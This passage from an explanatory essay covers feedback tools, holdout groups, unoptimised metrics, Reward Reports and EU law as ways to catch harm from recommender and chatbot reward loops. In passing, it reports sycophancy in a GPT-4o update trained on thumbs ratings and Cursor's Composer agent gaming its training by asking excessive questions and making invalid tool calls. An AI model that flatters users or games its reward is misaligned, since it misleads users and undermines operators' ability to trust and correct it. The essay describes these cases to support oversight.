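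Chatbots pose a different problem because developers also use feedback buttons to obtain training rewards. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined the feedback tools in 32 generative AI products. They asked 24 specialists at eBay, which collaborated on the research, to rate a selection of these tools. Common faults included tools that were hard to find, unclear wording and little attention to what users gain from giving feedback. The team then designed a prototype and tested it with 13 eBay buyers and sellers.

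Unclear feedback can directly affect training. If Meta had offered users a short menu of reasons, it might have learned whether those who gave its chatbot a heart after a farewell liked the farewell or the earlier help. Frik and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback on particular parts of a system was more useful for training than feedback on the whole answer, and combining several types of feedback worked best. They also cite a study of 1,500 people in 75 countries in which average ratings hid the preferences of minority groups.

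More detailed forms take more effort, so fewer people may complete them, and those who do may be less typical users. A menu also cannot capture harm that users don't notice. Frik and colleagues studied whether feedback tools were usable and informative but did not train a model on the results, so the benefit to training has not yet been shown.

### Keeping some users and measures out of the loop

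An operator that makes hundreds of changes a year can cause gradual harm even if it tests each one. Suppose 50 changes each reduce users' satisfaction by 0.1%. Each loss is probably too small to detect, and a test that compares this week's version with last week's won't measure the total loss of 4.9%.

Operators can measure the effect of a set of changes by comparing other users with a *holdout group*, randomly chosen users who do not receive the changes for months or years. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* used one of Facebook's holdout groups, a random 0.5% of users, who have seen no ads since 2013. In 2022, researchers surveyed over 53,000 people from this group and from the users who do see ads, with incentives to reveal how much they valued access to Facebook. There was no statistically significant difference between the two groups' valuations.

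This is useful evidence that years of ads did not greatly reduce the value people placed on Facebook. It does not conflict with Google's findings on ads blindness, because people can learn to ignore ads and still value the site. Holdouts also have drawbacks. With nearly 3 billion users, a 0.5% holdout is up to 15 million people who bring in no advertising income. When the change being tested is an improvement, people in the holdout go without it.

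An average across users can also hide groups that are adapting in opposite directions. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) ran long experiments on LinkedIn and found that groups of members adapted to ads differently (*Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*). An operator should therefore check separately how heavy users, new users and vulnerable users are changing.

Holdouts, like the live feed experiments, measure user adaptation better than they measure behavioural feedback. If an operator keeps 1% of users on an old ranking formula but retrains the underlying model on everyone's clicks, the new formula's effects will reach the holdout through the model. To avoid this, the operator would have to freeze the old model or train a separate one only on the holdout's data.

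Operators can also keep some measurements out of the reward. Cursor noticed Composer's excessive questions because it was monitoring how often the agent edited code. OpenAI's A/B tests, by contrast, included the thumbs ratings that its training had rewarded, and the company later promised separate tests for sycophancy. Oralytics's algorithm learned from brushing quality minus a penalty for prompts, but its designers evaluated it on brushing quality alone. If the penalty had reduced prompting so much that people brushed less, the designers would have seen it in the evaluation.

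The most useful outside measurements differ in kind from the reward. If a coding agent earns rewards for edits that users keep, the operator might count the bugs traced to those edits a month later. The operator of a chatbot that learns from immediate ratings could ask some users several weeks later whether they regret following its advice. Such measurements are slow and expensive, but they need to cover only a sample of users.

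### Does every new metric become a target?

A sceptic could object that all of these measures will eventually fail, because once an operator rewards a metric, its models and users will find ways to raise it without improving what it was supposed to represent. This happened with Facebook's points for comments. It could also happen to a survey score if creators begged viewers for high ratings or the ranking system learned which videos put people in a generous mood.

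No metric is safe forever, but operators still have reason to replace watch time and clicks, which are already targets that people have had years to learn to exploit. A replacement is better if it is harder to raise the score without doing what the operator wants. Any publisher can provoke comments, for example, but it is harder to influence a survey shown at random to a few viewers. However, a model trained on the answers has far more opportunity than any individual publisher to find the survey's weaknesses.

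Google's approach also lets the company detect the problem. Its quick metric predicts the result of a slow experiment, which the company can rerun when it has doubts. If the prediction no longer matches the result, the company can repair the metric. Operators that adopt a survey once and then only watch the score have no such check.

A metric can become a target even if it is left out of the training reward. When managers use a satisfaction survey to choose which version to release, they create an outer loop like the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Suppose a company tests 20 equally good versions with a survey whose random error has a standard deviation of 0.5%. The highest-scoring version will appear about 0.9% better than average purely by luck. Retesting that version on new users would remove this error, but it would not reveal whether the version had learned to please people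 only in the survey. To check that, the operator would also need a measurement that played no part in the choice.

### Writing down what the system is for

These checks are of little use if operators have forgotten why they chose the system's reward. Gilbert and colleagues designed Reward Reports to record these reasons. The reports are "living documents" that operators revise whenever the system or their understanding of it changes. Model Cards, an earlier type of documentation, describe a trained model at one point in time, but not why its designers chose its objective or what evidence would show that the choice was wrong.

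A Reward Report covers the system's purpose, the people it affects, the reward and how the operator measures it, and the tests it must pass. It also lists known failures and metrics the operator monitors but does not optimise. The last part, on maintenance, sets out when the next review is due and which events should trigger an earlier one, and a changelog records each revision.

Composer's invalid tool calls show how this could help. A report would have had to state that Cursor discarded examples with invalid calls, which might have led someone to ask what the model could gain from producing them. A sudden rise in invalid calls could have served as an update trigger. After the repair, the changelog would have recorded that invalid calls now counted as failures, so a later engineer would know not to start discarding them again.

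The paper's main example is a report on Meta's BlenderBot 3, a chatbot whose users could flag bad replies. The report, whose writers don't list Meta as an employer, shows how much outsiders can piece together about a system. But only Meta could keep the changelog up to date or say what rise in flagged replies would lead it to change the reward. Gilbert and colleagues also wrote reports on a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic control project, and set up a public repository that anyone can contribute to.

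Companies do not appear to have adopted Reward Reports for their live products. Some publish part of the same information in other forms, usually after a problem, as OpenAI did after the GPT-4o update. A Reward Report would have required OpenAI to write down some of that information before the release.

Clinical trials are closer to the ideal. Oralytics had US government funding, so the team had to register the algorithm in advance and avoid improvised changes. Trella and colleagues therefore specified backup procedures for technical failures. When the algorithm's servers went down in November 2023, for example, 23 participants' phones kept using the last schedule they had received. Researchers can later find out exactly what the system did on those days, which is rarely possible with a commercial recommender.

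Documentation takes staff time, and a detailed report could also help competitors or show publishers exactly what to exploit. Secrecy offers limited protection, however, since publishers worked out that comments mattered to Facebook without seeing its table of points. An operator could publish the aims and the changelog but show the exact weights only to auditors. No experiment has tested whether Reward Reports prevent harm, so the case for them rests on failures that operators might have caught with better records.

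### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main factors that their recommender systems use, and any options people have to change them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Every year, they must assess whether their systems create serious risks, for instance to public health or elections, and they must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

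The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, €120 million against X. That case concerned X's blue ticks, advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not its ranking. In February 2026, however, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the law through addictive design features, including endless scrolling, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations.

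The duty to offer a feed without profiling lets users leave a personalised control loop, but it doesn't change the default reward for everyone who stays, as most X users in Gauthier and colleagues' sample had before the study. The duty to reduce risks could have more effect, because a regulator can use it to question the reward itself. The Commission needs evidence of how a feed affects people over months to enforce that duty, and the platforms hold most of the data that could provide it.
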